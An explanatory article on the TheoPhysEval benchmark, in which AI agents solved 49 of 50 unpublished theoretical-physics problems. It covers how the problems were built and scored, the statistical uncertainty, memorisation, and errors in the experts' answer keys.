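# Can AI that solved 49 of 50 physics problems drive discovery in physics?

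## What physicists are arguing about, and the background

AI systems can now do calculations in theoretical physics that take a leading specialist about a day, and they make almost no errors. Physicists disagree about whether this means the systems can also discover something new about nature. In October, *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested several AI systems on 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics. The best system, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, solved 49. Computing costs averaged less than three dollars a problem.

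Researchers outside OpenAI ran the test. Suvrat Raju, a physicist at the International Centre for Theoretical Sciences in Bengaluru, coordinated it with Praneeth Netrapalli of Google DeepMind. Physicists at universities and institutes in several countries supplied the problems. Google DeepMind competes with OpenAI, so any commercial bias is unlikely to have favoured Astra.

Chandra and colleagues conclude from the score that AI can solve verifiable problems in theoretical physics with great accuracy. They write that no AI system working alone has yet produced a notable breakthrough in the field, but they expect AI to speed up discovery soon. They describe solving a problem that somebody else has stated as only one part of research, and a late one. What the score means for discovery depends on what the other parts are and whether AI can do them too.

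### Theory, experiment and the steps of discovery

Theoretical physicists describe the world mathematically, as Newton did with his law of gravitation, and work out what their descriptions imply. Experimental physicists build instruments, from table-top lasers to particle accelerators many kilometres around, and measure what happens. Astronomers observe stars because they cannot experiment on them. Either theory or experiment can be ahead. Experimenters discovered superconductivity, the loss of all electrical resistance in some very cold metals, in 1911, but theorists did not explain it until 1957.

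Chandra and colleagues divide a theorist's work into building a theory, choosing the right questions to ask of it, turning those questions into concrete calculations, and doing the calculations. Their list leaves out measurement, so testing the result against nature adds a fifth step of discovery.

The bending of starlight by the Sun went through all five. Albert Einstein built a theory, general relativity, which he completed in 1915 and in which mass curves space and time. He chose to ask whether the theory makes a ray of light change direction when it passes near a heavy body. To turn the question into a calculation, he considered a ray of light from a distant star just grazing the edge of the Sun, treated the Sun as a perfect sphere and left out everything else in the sky. The calculation gives an angle of 4GM/(c²R), where G is the constant that sets the strength of gravity, M is the mass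 of the Sun, c is the speed of light and R is the Sun's radius. Using the measured values gives 1.75 arcseconds, about one two-thousandth of a degree.

The test came in May 1919, when British astronomers photographed stars close to the Sun during a total eclipse, which blocked the glare that normally hides them. They compared these photographs with others of the same stars taken at night. The team at Sobral in Brazil measured a shift of 1.98 arcseconds and the team on the island of Príncipe measured 1.61, both with wide margins of error.

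Newton's theory also predicts a deflection if we treat light as a stream of very fast particles. The angle is 2GM/(c²R), or about 0.87 arcseconds, which is half of Einstein's. Each calculation is correct given its theory, so the astronomers could not have worked out by recalculating which angle they would find on their plates.

A TheoPhysEval problem starts at roughly the same point as the grazing ray, after somebody has picked the theory and the case. The problem is well-posed, meaning it is stated precisely enough to have a single definite answer that can be checked. Part of the difficulty may still lie in finding the right equations and adapting them, so setting up a calculation is not sharply separate from doing it. Choosing the question is much more clearly separate from both. Physicists call the judgement of which questions are worth pursuing "taste", and nobody has an agreed way to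 score it.

### Agents, harnesses and benchmarks

GPT-6 Astra is a large language model, a program trained on an enormous amount of text to produce text. Physicists have used other kinds of AI for years, mostly to sift data from accelerators and telescopes. Unlike those systems, language models can attempt the reading, deriving and writing that theorists do.

A language model alone can only write text. An AI agent is a language model joined to software, called a harness, that runs its steps and lets it use tools such as a search engine or a programming environment. The two work in a loop. For the starlight problem, the model might write a short script that traces the ray's path. The harness runs the script and returns the output. If the output shows that the ray started too close to the Sun for an accurate answer, the model might write a better script. The loop ends when the model gives a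 final answer. OpenAI's Codex is a harness, and so is Claude Code, which its competitor Anthropic makes for the Claude models. Both are ordinary commercial products that programmers use every day. Astra ran in Codex, and nobody gave it hints along the way.

A score therefore measures a model and its harness together. The same model may do better or worse with different software around it, and Chandra and colleagues leave open whether harnesses built specifically for science would have raised the scores.

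A benchmark is a fixed set of problems with a scoring rule, which people use to compare AI systems. TheoPhysEval was scored by comparing each final answer with an answer key, a set of reference answers that experts supplied. The organisers asked for unpublished work because language models learn from so much of the internet that their training data may include a published problem and its solution. Researchers call a benchmark saturated when the best systems score so high that it no longer tells them apart. Kagan-Kans (2026) points out in *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* that TheoPhysEval was saturated before its release.

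### The results in mathematics

The physics score came during a run of AI results in mathematics. On September 8, 2026, OpenAI released a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how liquids and gases flow. Mathematicians had long wanted to know whether a flow that starts smooth must stay smooth under these equations, and the problem carried a million-dollar prize. The AI proof shows that the solution can instead break down, or "blow up", after a finite time.

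On October 6 OpenAI followed by releasing 722 manuscripts, and it withdrew three preprints a day later. Retraction Watch (October 2026), in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...*, reported that the papers contained solutions or progress on 372 problems and that a sign error led to the withdrawals.

Then, on November 20, the mathematician Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture with deep consequences for how prime numbers are distributed. Newpost's *Τεχνητή νοημοσύνη στη φυσική* (2026), a Greek article on AI in physics, says it was perhaps the most important open problem in mathematics. Independent researchers have since confirmed the proof, according to 虎嗅网's *数学刚被AI“攻陷”，物理学家会是下一批吗？* (2026), a Chinese article on whether physicists will be next. Some critics called the release hasty and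 the manuscript hard to follow.

Such a proof can be certain even if it is hard for people to read, because mathematicians can have a machine check it. A formal proof is a mathematical proof written in code that a program such as Lean checks line by line. For example, to prove that the sum of two even numbers is even, a person or an AI first defines an even number in Lean as twice some whole number. The proof then takes two even numbers, a = 2m and b = 2n, and derives a + b = 2(m + n) from a rule of arithmetic that Lean has already checked. Because m + n is a whole number, a + b is even. Lean accepts the proof if every line follows from the definitions and earlier results, and rejects it otherwise.

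The same procedure works for proofs of any length. 凤凰网's *数学已被AI攻陷，物理学还能撑多久？* (2026) puts the code for the Riemann proof at about 17 million lines, far more than anyone will read. People still have to check that the statement at the top is the one they wanted to prove, but that statement is short. Only about 45% of OpenAI's October papers came with proof code that a computer can check, according to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (November 2026). Human readers have to check the rest.

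虎嗅网 compares mathematics to a game with a referee. Physics has a referee for only part of its work. A proof checker could confirm that general relativity predicts a 1.75-arcsecond bend in starlight passing the Sun's edge and that Newton's theory predicts 0.87, but it could not determine which angle to expect at the next eclipse. Physicists also seldom write out their calculations strictly enough for a program like Lean, because they rely on approximations that work well but that no one has proved must work. This is one reason a test of AI in physics needs an answer key.

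AI's results in mathematics had unsettled people even before the Riemann proof. On October 5, Quanta Magazine's *Is AI the End of Math As We Know It?* (2026) summed up mathematicians' mood as "grief, anger, and a desperate search for fresh ideas". Four days later, in *What Does AI Solving Hard Math Problems Really Mean?* (2026), the astrophysicist Adam Frank took up the claim that AI would soon "solve physics" as well. He wrote that the achievement in mathematics was real, but that people had given the machines both the problems and the record of earlier work on them.

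Frank's objection also applies to TheoPhysEval, where people chose every question too. In another respect, the evidence from mathematics is much stronger than that from physics. Nobody had been able to settle the Riemann hypothesis or the Navier–Stokes problem, so the AI systems had to find new arguments, whereas an expert had already solved every one of the physics problems by known methods. Anyone who expects physics to go the way of mathematics is therefore relying not only on the 49 correct answers but also on the assumption that the ability to find new proofs will carry over to a science whose biggest open questions lack a precise statement. Physicists looking for a theory of quantum gravity, which would join general relativity to quantum mechanics, have no one-sentence statement to prove, as mathematicians had with the Riemann hypothesis.

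### The press takes up the question

Kagan-Kans published his interviews with Raju and half a dozen other theorists on November 17. He found that they were using language models more and more and producing papers faster. But he doubted that physics would follow mathematics, because experiment ties physics to the real world and because its largest questions are so open that nobody can tell how quickly AI will help with them.

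The New York Times brought the matter to a general audience at the end of the month, in an article by Kenneth Chang with Katrina Miller. The Brazilian newspaper Estadão ran a Portuguese version on November 29, titled *Físicos correm contra a IA para resolver mistérios do Universo* ("Physicists race against AI to solve mysteries of the Universe"). The article begins with Janna Levin, a theoretical astrophysicist at Barnard College in New York, who is hurrying to finish a project so that it will bear a date from before AI could have done it. She would not describe the work in detail, in case somebody typed the idea into a model and published first.

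InoSMI, a Russian site that translates the foreign press, carried the article on December 1 as Чанг (2026), *Определена отрасль знаний, где ИИ бессилен* ("A field of knowledge where AI is powerless has been identified"). A longer version of the headline adds that only people can work in that field. Nothing in the translated text supports the headline. Chang writes that AI is already speeding up physicists' research. His narrower claim is that neither people nor machines can make a major advance in physics by thought alone, because only observations and experiments can show which of several consistent theories is right.

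The Arabic coverage was more accurate. Sky News Arabia's *حل 49 من 50 مسألة* presents the score as evidence that AI can help researchers with complex calculations, and leaves open whether AI could lead to a discovery that changes our understanding of nature.

The coverage includes three views, and a physicist can hold more than one. The first is that AI is mainly a strong aid to calculation. Juan Maldacena, among the most eminent living theorists, told Kagan-Kans that he uses it "to do some calculations, search the literature". The second is that the need for experiments limits what AI can do. Marcela Carena, who directs the Perimeter Institute for Theoretical Physics in Canada, argues in Чанг's article that a theory may be free of contradiction and still not describe nature. The third is that AI could lead to new understanding. Jim Halverson of Northeastern University hopes that physicists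 will use it to build intellectual structures as new to our age as skyscrapers were to the industrial one. He also advises Physical Superintelligence, a startup that applies AI to physics, so he has a stake in the outcome. Maldacena's and Carena's views are compatible, since even excellent calculations would still have to be tested by experiments or observations. Halverson's hope needs more evidence, because a good score on other people's problems is only weak evidence that AI can help build a new theory.

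## How the fifty problems were chosen, run and scored

Chandra and colleagues describe their fifty problems as "turn-the-crank" research, in which a physicist uses a known technique to extend an existing result to a new case. The answers are strictly new, and some are good enough to publish, but none would change its field. The organisers advised contributors to publish any important result directly instead of submitting it, so the collection contains no important open question.

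Thirty-two physicists contributed problems. Each problem had to relate to current research, and its contributor had to know a solution already. The solution had to be simple to check, difficult to guess, and impossible to look up in the literature or anywhere else. The organisers also asked contributors not to publish their solutions in the near future.

Some contributors met these conditions by using a result from their research notes that they had never bothered to publish. More of them altered a calculation from one of their recent papers, for instance by changing a parameter, so that the old answer gave no clue to the new one. They could then find the new answer by adjusting existing code, while anyone else would have to find the paper, understand it and rebuild the calculation before making the change.

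The organisers asked experts for the hardest problems they could think of, but did not exclude problems that an AI agent could solve. Some benchmark designers do, which guarantees low scores at the start. TheoPhysEval's high scores are partly due to this choice, which also makes them a better guide to how often an agent would succeed at the calculations theorists encounter in their work.

The fifty problems fall under eleven themes: quantum field theory (7), gravitation and cosmology (6), classical physics (5), stochastic processes and biological physics (5), quantum phases of matter (5), scattering amplitudes (5), holography and entanglement (5), electronic structure theory (4), nonequilibrium statistical mechanics (3), lattice theories (3) and particle physics (2). They include problems about air or water flowing over a flat plate, two kinds of virus competing for the same bacteria, and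 a game in which two players hide in three holes and take turns bombing the holes. Chandra and colleagues doubt that any physicist has the expertise to attempt more than a fraction of the fifty.

### The Page time of a black string

One of the holography problems, an example of routine calculation by established methods, is to find the "Page time" of a "black string" between two "branes" in "AdS₄". The problem is stated in two sentences, and nearly every noun in them is a technical term.

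The Page time comes from the study of black holes. In the 1970s, Stephen Hawking calculated that a black hole gives off faint radiation. The radiation and the black hole share a quantum link called entanglement, which physicists measure with an entropy. If a black hole can evaporate completely without destroying information, this entropy has to rise at first and later fall back to zero. Don Page worked out this curve in 1993, and the Page time is when the entropy stops rising.

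AdS₄ is anti-de Sitter space, a curved spacetime with an edge, with three dimensions of space and one of time. Theorists like to study it because of holography, the idea that gravity inside the space is equivalent to a quantum theory without gravity at the edge. Holography turns a hard question about entropy into one about geometry, because the entropy is proportional to the area of the surface inside the space that has the least area, like a soap film on a wire frame. A brane is a sheet on which the space ends. In this problem two branes, each at 18 degrees from the vertical, meet in a line called the defect. A black string is a black hole stretched along an extra direction, in this case from one brane to the other.

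The smaller of two surfaces determines the entropy. The first runs from the defect to a brane, and its area is constant. The second runs from the defect through the black string's horizon to a matching defect on the far side, and its area grows because the black string's interior stretches with time. The second surface is smaller at first, so the entropy rises until the two areas are equal, at the Page time, and then stays constant.

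A human solver would probably begin by finding a paper on the same set-up, which the problem does not name. Geng, Karch and colleagues (2020) did the calculation in five dimensions in *Information Transfer with a Gravitating Bath*. They studied what happens to the Page curve when gravity acts on the radiation as well as on the black hole, and found that the usual curve vanishes but the entanglement between the left and right halves of the system still follows a Page curve. Raju was a co-author.

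The next step is to adapt their equations from five dimensions to four. Let u be the distance from the defect, scaled so that the horizon is at u = 1, and let μ be the angle around the defect, from one brane to the other. In a spacetime of D dimensions, the surface that ends on a brane has the area

A = ∫ √(u² dμ² + du²/h) / (u sin μ)^(D−2), where h = 1 − u^(D−2),

for each unit of its width in the remaining directions. In five dimensions D − 2 is 3, so the formula contains (u sin μ)³ and h = 1 − u³. In four dimensions the cubes become squares. The surface through the horizon needs a similar change, along with extra terms for time.

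Nobody can solve the resulting equations with pen and paper, so the third step is to write a script that solves them numerically. Some terms in the equations become infinite at the end points, so the solver has to work out an approximate solution close to each such point and start the computation a small distance away. The script then uses a method called shooting. It guesses an unknown starting value, follows the surface to the other end, measures how far it misses, corrects the guess and tries again.

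Finally, the solver computes the two areas and finds the time when they are equal. Raju already had the five-dimensional calculation and needed about a day for the four-dimensional one. Chandra and colleagues estimate that, before the current generation of agents, other experts would have needed several days, and that only a few people knew both the physics and the numerical methods.

Astra, for $1.78, and Anthropic's Opus 5.5 both solved the problem. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash and the Chinese model GLM 5.3 found the right formulas on the web but didn't convert them from five dimensions to four. The temperature given in the problem, 1/(2π), was a clue that they needed converting. A black string with its horizon at u = 1 has a temperature of (D − 2)/(4π) in D dimensions, which is 1/(2π) in four dimensions but 3/(4π) in five.

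Without web access, Gemini, GLM and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, another Chinese model, made a different mistake. They calculated the length of the shortest curve instead of the area of the smallest surface. The two are the same in a three-dimensional spacetime, a popular case for such calculations, because D − 2 is 1. An expert would have noticed either mistake quickly. In each case the agent took a correct method from a related problem and did not adapt it, which is the one thing that altered versions of published calculations are good at testing.

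### From a formula to a number

Chandra and colleagues asked only for numerical answers, such as the Page time, so that a program could compare them with the answer key. Many calculations in theoretical physics end in a formula instead, and two correct formulas can look different. Another language model could have judged whether two formulas were equal, but its mistakes would have added errors to the scores.

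Their example is a problem about axions, hypothetical particles that may make up dark matter. The original question was how often an axion turns into light by scattering off the electrons in a solid. The answer is a formula containing the solid's dielectric function, which describes how the material responds to an electric field. To get a numerical answer, the organisers specified the dielectric function of a material that absorbs energy only at 16.6 electronvolts. They also fixed the strength of the axion's coupling to light, the refractive index and the axion's speed. The agent then had to give the rate for axion masses of 25 and 15 electronvolts.

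The rate for the heavier axion depends on the exact form of the formula, so nobody could plausibly guess it. The lighter axion tests whether an agent checks the energy threshold before putting numbers into a formula. The axions move at a thousandth of the speed of light, so they carry hardly any energy beyond their mass. The lighter one's 15 electronvolts is below the minimum of 16.6 that the material can absorb, so by conservation of energy the rate should be zero. In general, the organisers supplied values for irrelevant quantities as well as relevant ones, so the list of inputs does not reveal which belong in the formula.

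This protection is weaker when the answer is a small whole number, which the agent could guess. In one particle physics problem, for example, the agent has to count the independent terms in an expression for a particle made of two quarks and two antiquarks. But most of the problems require decimals or a list of results, so lucky guesses cannot account for a score near 49.

### The runs and the scores

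Chandra and colleagues tested five agents on two tracks. On the realistic track, an agent could search the web and use local tools, such as a programming environment. On the isolated track, it had only the local tools. The organisers regard the realistic track as the better guide to how useful an agent is to a working physicist, who has no reason to avoid the literature. The isolated track better shows what a model knows by itself. An automated check found no case of an agent breaking out of its isolated environment.

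The agents worked on rented virtual machines with two processors and four gigabytes of memory each, less than an ordinary laptop has. The organisers set no limit on cost, but a run that took longer than eight hours counted as a failure. They allowed twenty hours for a chain of four problems in which the agent writes a program from scratch to calculate the properties of a crystal. Every model ran at its highest reasoning effort setting. Each agent attempted the set once on each track.

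| Agent (harness) | Realistic track | Isolated track | Cost, realistic track |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (Codex) | 49 | 46 | $116.28 |
| Opus 5.5 (Claude Code) | 46 | 46 | $240.43 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Antigravity) | 34 | 31 | $95.01 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash (Codex) | 27 | 25 | $37.42 |
| GLM 5.3 (Claude Code) | 21 | 26 | $311.71 |

The cost for GLM is calculated at list prices, but the organisers had a subscription and paid $180 for both tracks together.

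Astra cost $116.28 for the 50 problems, an average of $2.33 each. The cheapest run cost 42 cents and the most expensive, on particles swirling around a pair of vortices, cost $10.30. Opus averaged $4.81 a problem and DeepSeek 75 cents. Spending more did not reliably lead to a better answer. DeepSeek failed its most expensive problem, the Page time, which cost $6.38. These figures cover only computing, not the work of the physicists who wrote the questions and checked the answers.

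The problems varied widely in difficulty. All five agents solved 14 of the problems on the realistic track, so those 14 don't distinguish strong agents from weak ones. Only Astra and Opus solved another seven, including the Page time. Only Astra solved three more, and no agent solved the remaining one. Opus missed one of those three because it kept reaching its output limit and never gave an answer, which is hardly a failure of physics. On another, it took its starting conditions from a published paper although the problem specified different ones.

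In *GPT-6 Astra*, its announcement of the model, OpenAI had reported that Astra scored 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems. Astra scored the same percentage on the fifty physics problems, in a test that OpenAI did not run.

### How precise is 49 out of 50?

Fifty problems are not many, and a slightly different fifty could have given a different score. A common way to express this is the Wilson interval, which works well for proportions close to 100%. For a proportion p out of n trials, the interval is

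[p + z²/(2n) ± z √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n),

with z = 1.96 for 95% confidence. Putting in p = 0.98 and n = 50 gives a range from 89.5% to 99.6%. If the problems were a random sample of some large pool, then a success rate of nine in ten across the whole pool would be compatible with Astra's 49, and so would a rate above 99%.

However, the fifty problems are not a random sample, because contributors chose them and included only problems with a checkable answer. The problems are also not independent. The four about the crystal build on one another, and GLM got all four wrong on the realistic track because of a sign error near the start. Three other problems are about the same kind of duality between quantum field theories, with different numbers, and another three are about the same type of crystal lattice. The interval doesn't account for any of this, so the real uncertainty is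 larger.

It also doesn't account for chance within a run. Language models choose their words partly at random, so an agent that solves a problem in one run may fail on it in another. A single run isn't enough to tell how often this would happen, but comparing the two tracks gives some idea. Opus scored 46 on both, yet it solved two problems only with the web and two others only without it. DeepSeek's totals differed by two, but ten of its fifty grades changed. Some of these changes must be due to web access, but changes in both directions suggest that chance plays a large part for the weaker agents.

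The ranking at the top is therefore less certain than the gap between the top and the rest. Astra beat Opus by three problems on the realistic track and tied with it on the isolated one. If two equally good agents disagreed on three problems, one or the other would win all three a quarter of the time. Chance is much less likely to explain why Gemini solved 15 fewer problems than Astra. But Gemini was a Flash model, one of Google's faster and cheaper ones, so this comparison is between different kinds of product.

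### The problem that no agent solved

Astra's one failure on the realistic track was a classical physics problem that reversed the usual task of calculating a curve from an equation. The agent received a picture of a curve and had to find the equation that produces it. The equation could have at most five terms, with round coefficients between −1000 and 1000 and no derivatives above first order. It also had to be autonomous, meaning that the time t does not appear in it on its own.

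The contributor had drawn the curve from this equation:

f′(t) = D^(1/5) f(t) − 5 D^(1/3) f(t) + 500 f(t − 1) + 550.

It contains two unusual kinds of term. D^(1/5) and D^(1/3) are fractional derivatives. A derivative of order 0 is the curve itself and a derivative of order 1 is its slope. These fractional derivatives are something in between, and they depend on all the earlier values of f. The delay term, 500 f(t − 1), depends on the value of f one unit of time earlier.

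The delay explains how the curve starts. The contributor set f to −1.1 for the whole unit of time before t = 0, and to almost zero at t = 0. Until t = 1, the delay term is therefore 500 × (−1.1) = −550, which cancels the constant 550, and the curve stays very close to zero. After t = 1, the delay term uses values of f near zero, so it no longer cancels the 550 and the curve rises sharply. In an ordinary first-order equation of this kind, the slope depends only on the present value of f, so no new effect can begin at a set time.

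Many mathematicians would not call this a differential equation without adding a qualifier such as "fractional" or "delay". Chandra and colleagues concede that the problem plays on the term and may look unfair. They kept it because physicists sometimes have to infer a process from imprecise data, and to relax their initial assumptions to do so. They would also have accepted any equation that fitted the curve well by eye, and they note that other equations with similar coefficients can fit it.

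Astra's run on this problem cost 42 cents, less than any of its others, so the agent must have done very little work before stopping. The instructions allowed an answer of 0 if no such equation existed, which may have made stopping easier. Opus's run cost $16.72 and also failed. In a separate private chat, Astra guessed that the equation would need fractional derivatives and a delay, but it did not search thoroughly enough to find the right numbers.

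One trick question is weak evidence for a general weakness. But this problem differs from most of the others in a way that matters for discovery, because no published calculation shows how to proceed and the solver has to question what the task's wording seems to allow. Chandra and colleagues expect that more such inverse problems could be constructed and would lower the agents' scores. They chose not to add more because they wanted the set to represent the hard problems that come up in research.

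### What the models had memorised

Taking away web search made little difference. Out of a possible 250 on each track, the five agents together solved 177 problems on the realistic track and 174 on the isolated one. Chandra and colleagues say the changes are well within the statistical uncertainty of a single run.

Many of the problems depend on detailed formulas from particular papers, and in most cases the organisers did not supply them. One problem is about a smooth geometry that resembles a black hole from far away but has no horizon. Its text gives values for symbols such as k, m and n, and refers to a 2016 paper for their meaning. A person could not begin without opening that paper. Astra and Opus each solved this problem and the Page time problem on the isolated track, where they could not open the 2016 paper.

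Chandra and colleagues conclude that the leading models have memorised large parts of the physics literature and can reproduce key formulas from it. An agent can also re-derive some results from general principles, which would explain the small gap equally well for many of the fifty problems. But re-derivation cannot explain the result on the problem with the undefined symbols, because an agent cannot derive someone else's choice of notation.

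Web access sometimes did harm, which also narrowed the gap. Opus took the wrong starting conditions from a paper it found online but used the correct ones on the isolated track. GLM scored five points higher without the web, largely because it avoided the sign error in the crystal problems. That chain of problems came with some of the key references attached, so an agent without web access was at less of a disadvantage.

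Without web access, Astra failed three problems it had solved with it: the flow over a flat plate, a charged particle in a modified version of electrodynamics, and one of the dualities. It wrongly dismissed two of them as impossible to solve. Astra spent $8.99 on the three problems on the realistic track and $2.44 on the isolated track. Some of the difference is the cost of reading web pages, but Astra's costs over the whole set fell by only 18%. Astra seems to have failed these problems more because it stopped too early than because it lacked a formula.

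The finding affects how much the test can show about originality. A model that can recall a paper has a head start on an altered version of its calculation, just as the paper's author would. The model still has to adapt the method and carry it through without mistakes. Astra and Opus did this well, and researchers use the same skill every day.

### Limits of the test

Chandra and colleagues cannot rule out that some answers leaked. As far as they know, none was public when they ran the tests, and one solution was published afterwards as part of a broader study. But some contributors had used AI tools to help solve their own problems, and the organisers do not know whether any of that material reached the companies' training data. A leak large enough to explain the results seems unlikely, because it would have had to cover dozens of problems from many people and reach the training data of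 both OpenAI and Anthropic before the companies released their models in September.

Contributors' use of AI creates a second difficulty. If a contributor relied on a model's wrong result, an agent that made the same mistake would earn a point. The answer key is therefore not completely independent of the systems being tested. Experts also corrected several of their own solutions after Astra disagreed with them, so the key was not fixed from the start. Tabarrok (2026), in *Astra Held Its Ground (Truth)*, singled out these corrections as the most remarkable part of the study.

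After the final runs, the organisers found that two problems did not fully specify their conventions. One, about a series for π, leaves open how many terms to subtract. The other, about wormholes, leaves open how to normalise certain quantities. The organisers accepted answers that used any of the conventions they saw among the agents. This could have changed an agent's score by at most two points.

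The choice of contributors matters more for how far the result extends, because the 98% applies to theoretical physics as those contributors practise it. The organisers invited people they knew, and half of the problems come from quantum field theory, particle physics, scattering amplitudes, holography and gravitation. Chandra and colleagues give another reason for the imbalance, which is that hard calculations with a definite answer arise naturally in some fields but are difficult to construct in others. No theme is devoted to nuclear, plasma or optical physics.

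Marking only the final answers also leaves the reasoning untested. *PHYRD* (2026), a benchmark in which AI systems reproduce and extend published results in theoretical physics, is based partly on the objection that a matching number does not make an argument valid. In one TheoPhysEval problem, for example, the agent must prove a result about random walks, but the grade depends on three numerical coefficients. In the wormhole problem, it must construct a solution in ten dimensions, and the grade again depends on three numbers. Chandra and colleagues' impression is that Astra often gets the intermediate physics right as well, but they did not measure this. Still, a long calculation with a wrong step rarely ends in the right decimals, so the scores are fairly good evidence that most of the reasoning was sound.

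Netrapalli, one of the organisers, works for Google DeepMind, which makes Gemini, the model that came third. More unusually, the organisers used three of the five tested models, Astra, Gemini and Opus, to write code for the evaluation, analyse the results and help prepare the manuscript. They have published the problems, the solutions and the configuration of the runs, and they encourage others to repeat the evaluation. Repeated runs would show how much of each score was luck, but not how the agents do on unseen problems, because the answers are now public.

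## Disputed answers and errors in the answer keys

When the organisers first marked Astra's answers, its score was in the "late eighties", with Opus close behind, according to a statement by Raju that Tabarrok quotes. The score rose to 98% because the experts who had supplied the answer key rechecked some of their solutions and found mistakes.

The organisers wanted to know where Astra was going wrong, so they gave it the experts' solutions and asked it to find its own errors, Kagan-Kans reports. Astra replied that the errors were in the experts' solutions, and pointed them out. The organisers took these objections to the experts, who in several cases found what Raju calls "subtle errors buried deep inside their calculations". Chandra and colleagues write that in all these cases Astra's answer matched the expert's corrected solution.

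One of the wrong answers came from Andreas Karch, a physicist at the University of Texas at Austin, who admitted the mistake to Kagan-Kans and now has Astra check his old papers. Karch is a leading specialist and co-wrote the paper on which the black-string problem is based.

Mistakes of this kind are understandable because the organisers needed unpublished results, which no journal referee had reviewed. In a blog post on October 14, Raju wrote that contributors who did not give up a possible publication had to "undertake a small research project just for us". Someone who adapts old code as a favour probably checks the result less often than someone who is about to publish it.

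### How many expert answers were wrong?

Each of the fifty problems is worth two percentage points, so Astra's initial score in the late eighties means 43 or 44 correct answers. It ended with 49. The experts therefore probably got five or six answers wrong, or 10–12% of the total. This is an inference, and the initial score is only approximate. Some of the rise may also have come from the two problems with unclear conventions, for which the organisers accepted more than one answer, so the experts could have made as few as three errors.

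Fifty problems also give only a rough estimate of how often experts make mistakes in general. If five of the fifty answers were wrong, the 95% Wilson interval for the error rate runs from 4% to 21%.

These results suggest, but don't establish, that Astra is more accurate than the experts. If the estimate is right, Astra was correct and the expert wrong on five or six problems, and the reverse was true on one. But six tosses of a fair coin give a split of five to one or more uneven, in either direction, about 22% of the time. The two sides also worked under different conditions. The experts had the advantage of choosing problems they already knew how to solve, but no opponent was looking for mistakes in their work until Astra disagreed.

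### Did the rechecking inflate the score?

The organisers investigated only the answers that did not match the key. This procedure could raise Astra's score but not lower it. If Astra and an expert had both reached the same wrong number, the answer would have counted as correct and nobody would have had a reason to recheck it.

Even so, any inflation is limited to about ten percentage points. Before any corrections, Astra had matched 43 or 44 answers that experts had worked out without seeing its results. An agent that answered every problem correctly would have scored only 90% or 88% against a key with five or six errors.

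The expert and the agent are unlikely to reach the same wrong answer if they work independently. If each were wrong on 10% of problems, both would be wrong on 1%, or an average of half a problem in a set of fifty. Even then, their answers would usually differ, because most answers in TheoPhysEval are decimals or lists, and different mistakes, such as losing a factor of two and losing a minus sign, usually lead to different results. If one in ten of these double errors matched, the expected effect on the score would be a twentieth of a problem.

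But the calculations are not completely independent. An expert and an agent may both take a formula from a paper in which it is misprinted. Contributors who used AI tools may have copied a model's mistake. Some mistakes are also natural to make. In the Page time problem, for example, models from three companies calculated a length instead of an area. If the contributor had done the same, the key would have been wrong and answers with that mistake would have been marked correct.

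Opus's results provide a partial check on the experts' corrections. In at least one of its two runs, Opus gave an accepted answer to 48 of the 49 problems that Astra solved, so it reached all of the corrected answers except at most one. This makes it unlikely that Astra persuaded the experts to make a series of wrong corrections, although both models could have relied on the same faulty source because they learned from much of the same literature.

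That danger is real in other settings. *In defense of astrophysics* (Durrett, 2026) examines a project that used Claude Opus 5.5 to look for errors in published astrophysics papers. The project announced that it had audited 50,000 papers and found nearly 1,000 major errors. Most of the papers received only a shallow screening for signs such as plagiarism or chatbot text, which found very little. The AI alleged 872 major errors in a closer reading of 659 papers, an average of more than one per paper.

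Durrett, a computer scientist who works with astronomers, asked the astrophysicist Paul Torrey to look at a few of the allegations. The first concerned a paper comparing simulated galaxies with observed ones. Torrey thought the paper's claim of a match was perhaps generous but had evidence behind it. He also thought the AI's proposed correction relied too heavily on a calibration that the field generally avoids. Durrett concludes that many of the supposed errors were the AI's own. Torrey checked too few to show what share of the 872 allegations are false.

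The two cases differ in what the AI was asked to judge. A TheoPhysEval problem has one definite answer, and Astra had worked out its own before it saw the expert's. If Astra alleges a slip in a particular line of a calculation, the person who wrote that line can also check it. Whether a simulation matches observations well enough is partly a matter of judgement, and a model told to look for errors can always find something to object to. Astra's confidence was therefore weak evidence by itself, but the experts found the mistakes when they rechecked their calculations, which is much stronger evidence.

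The experts still decided each disputed case, although Tabarrok writes that the AI's answers had become the truth against which the experts were tested. The procedure would have been more convincing if a second expert had solved each disputed problem without seeing either answer, and if someone had rechecked a random sample of the problems on which Astra and the key agreed. Other physicists can still do the recheck with the published solutions.

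### An audit of six other benchmarks

TheoPhysEval's key has far fewer errors than the older benchmarks that Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) examined in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* They wanted to know why AI models scored poorly on physics benchmarks when physicists who used the same models thought them very capable. Most of the team are physicists and computer scientists at Yale, and some work at Jump Trading, a trading firm that helped pay for the study.

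The tests used three models older than those in TheoPhysEval: OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol, Anthropic's Fable 5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Three of the six benchmarks take their questions from existing exercises and examinations. UGPhysics covers undergraduate physics, PHYBench goes up to the level of the Physics Olympiad, and PRISM-Physics contains more advanced problems. Experts wrote the questions for the other three. HLE-Physics is the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, a large collection of difficult academic questions. CMT-Benchmark is about condensed matter theory, the study of solids and liquids, and CritPt contains research-level problems from most areas of physics.

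On the first three benchmarks and HLE-Physics, the team ran GPT-5.6-Sol on 502 questions. The benchmarks' own marking procedures accepted its answers to 252 questions and rejected its answers to 250. Physics PhD students then reviewed the rejected answers and put each into one of three categories:

- In 143 cases (57%), the question or the answer key was at fault.
- In 95 cases (38%), the question and key were sound and the model's answer was right, but the grader, the program or model that compares answers, had failed to recognise it.
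- In 12 cases (5%), the model had made a real error.

One faulty PRISM-Physics question asks whether an electron's time of flight from emission to detection is 330, 66 or 33 nanoseconds, but gives neither the distance nor the speed. GPT-5.6-Sol answered that the information was insufficient, and the benchmark marked this wrong because the answer key listed 33 nanoseconds.

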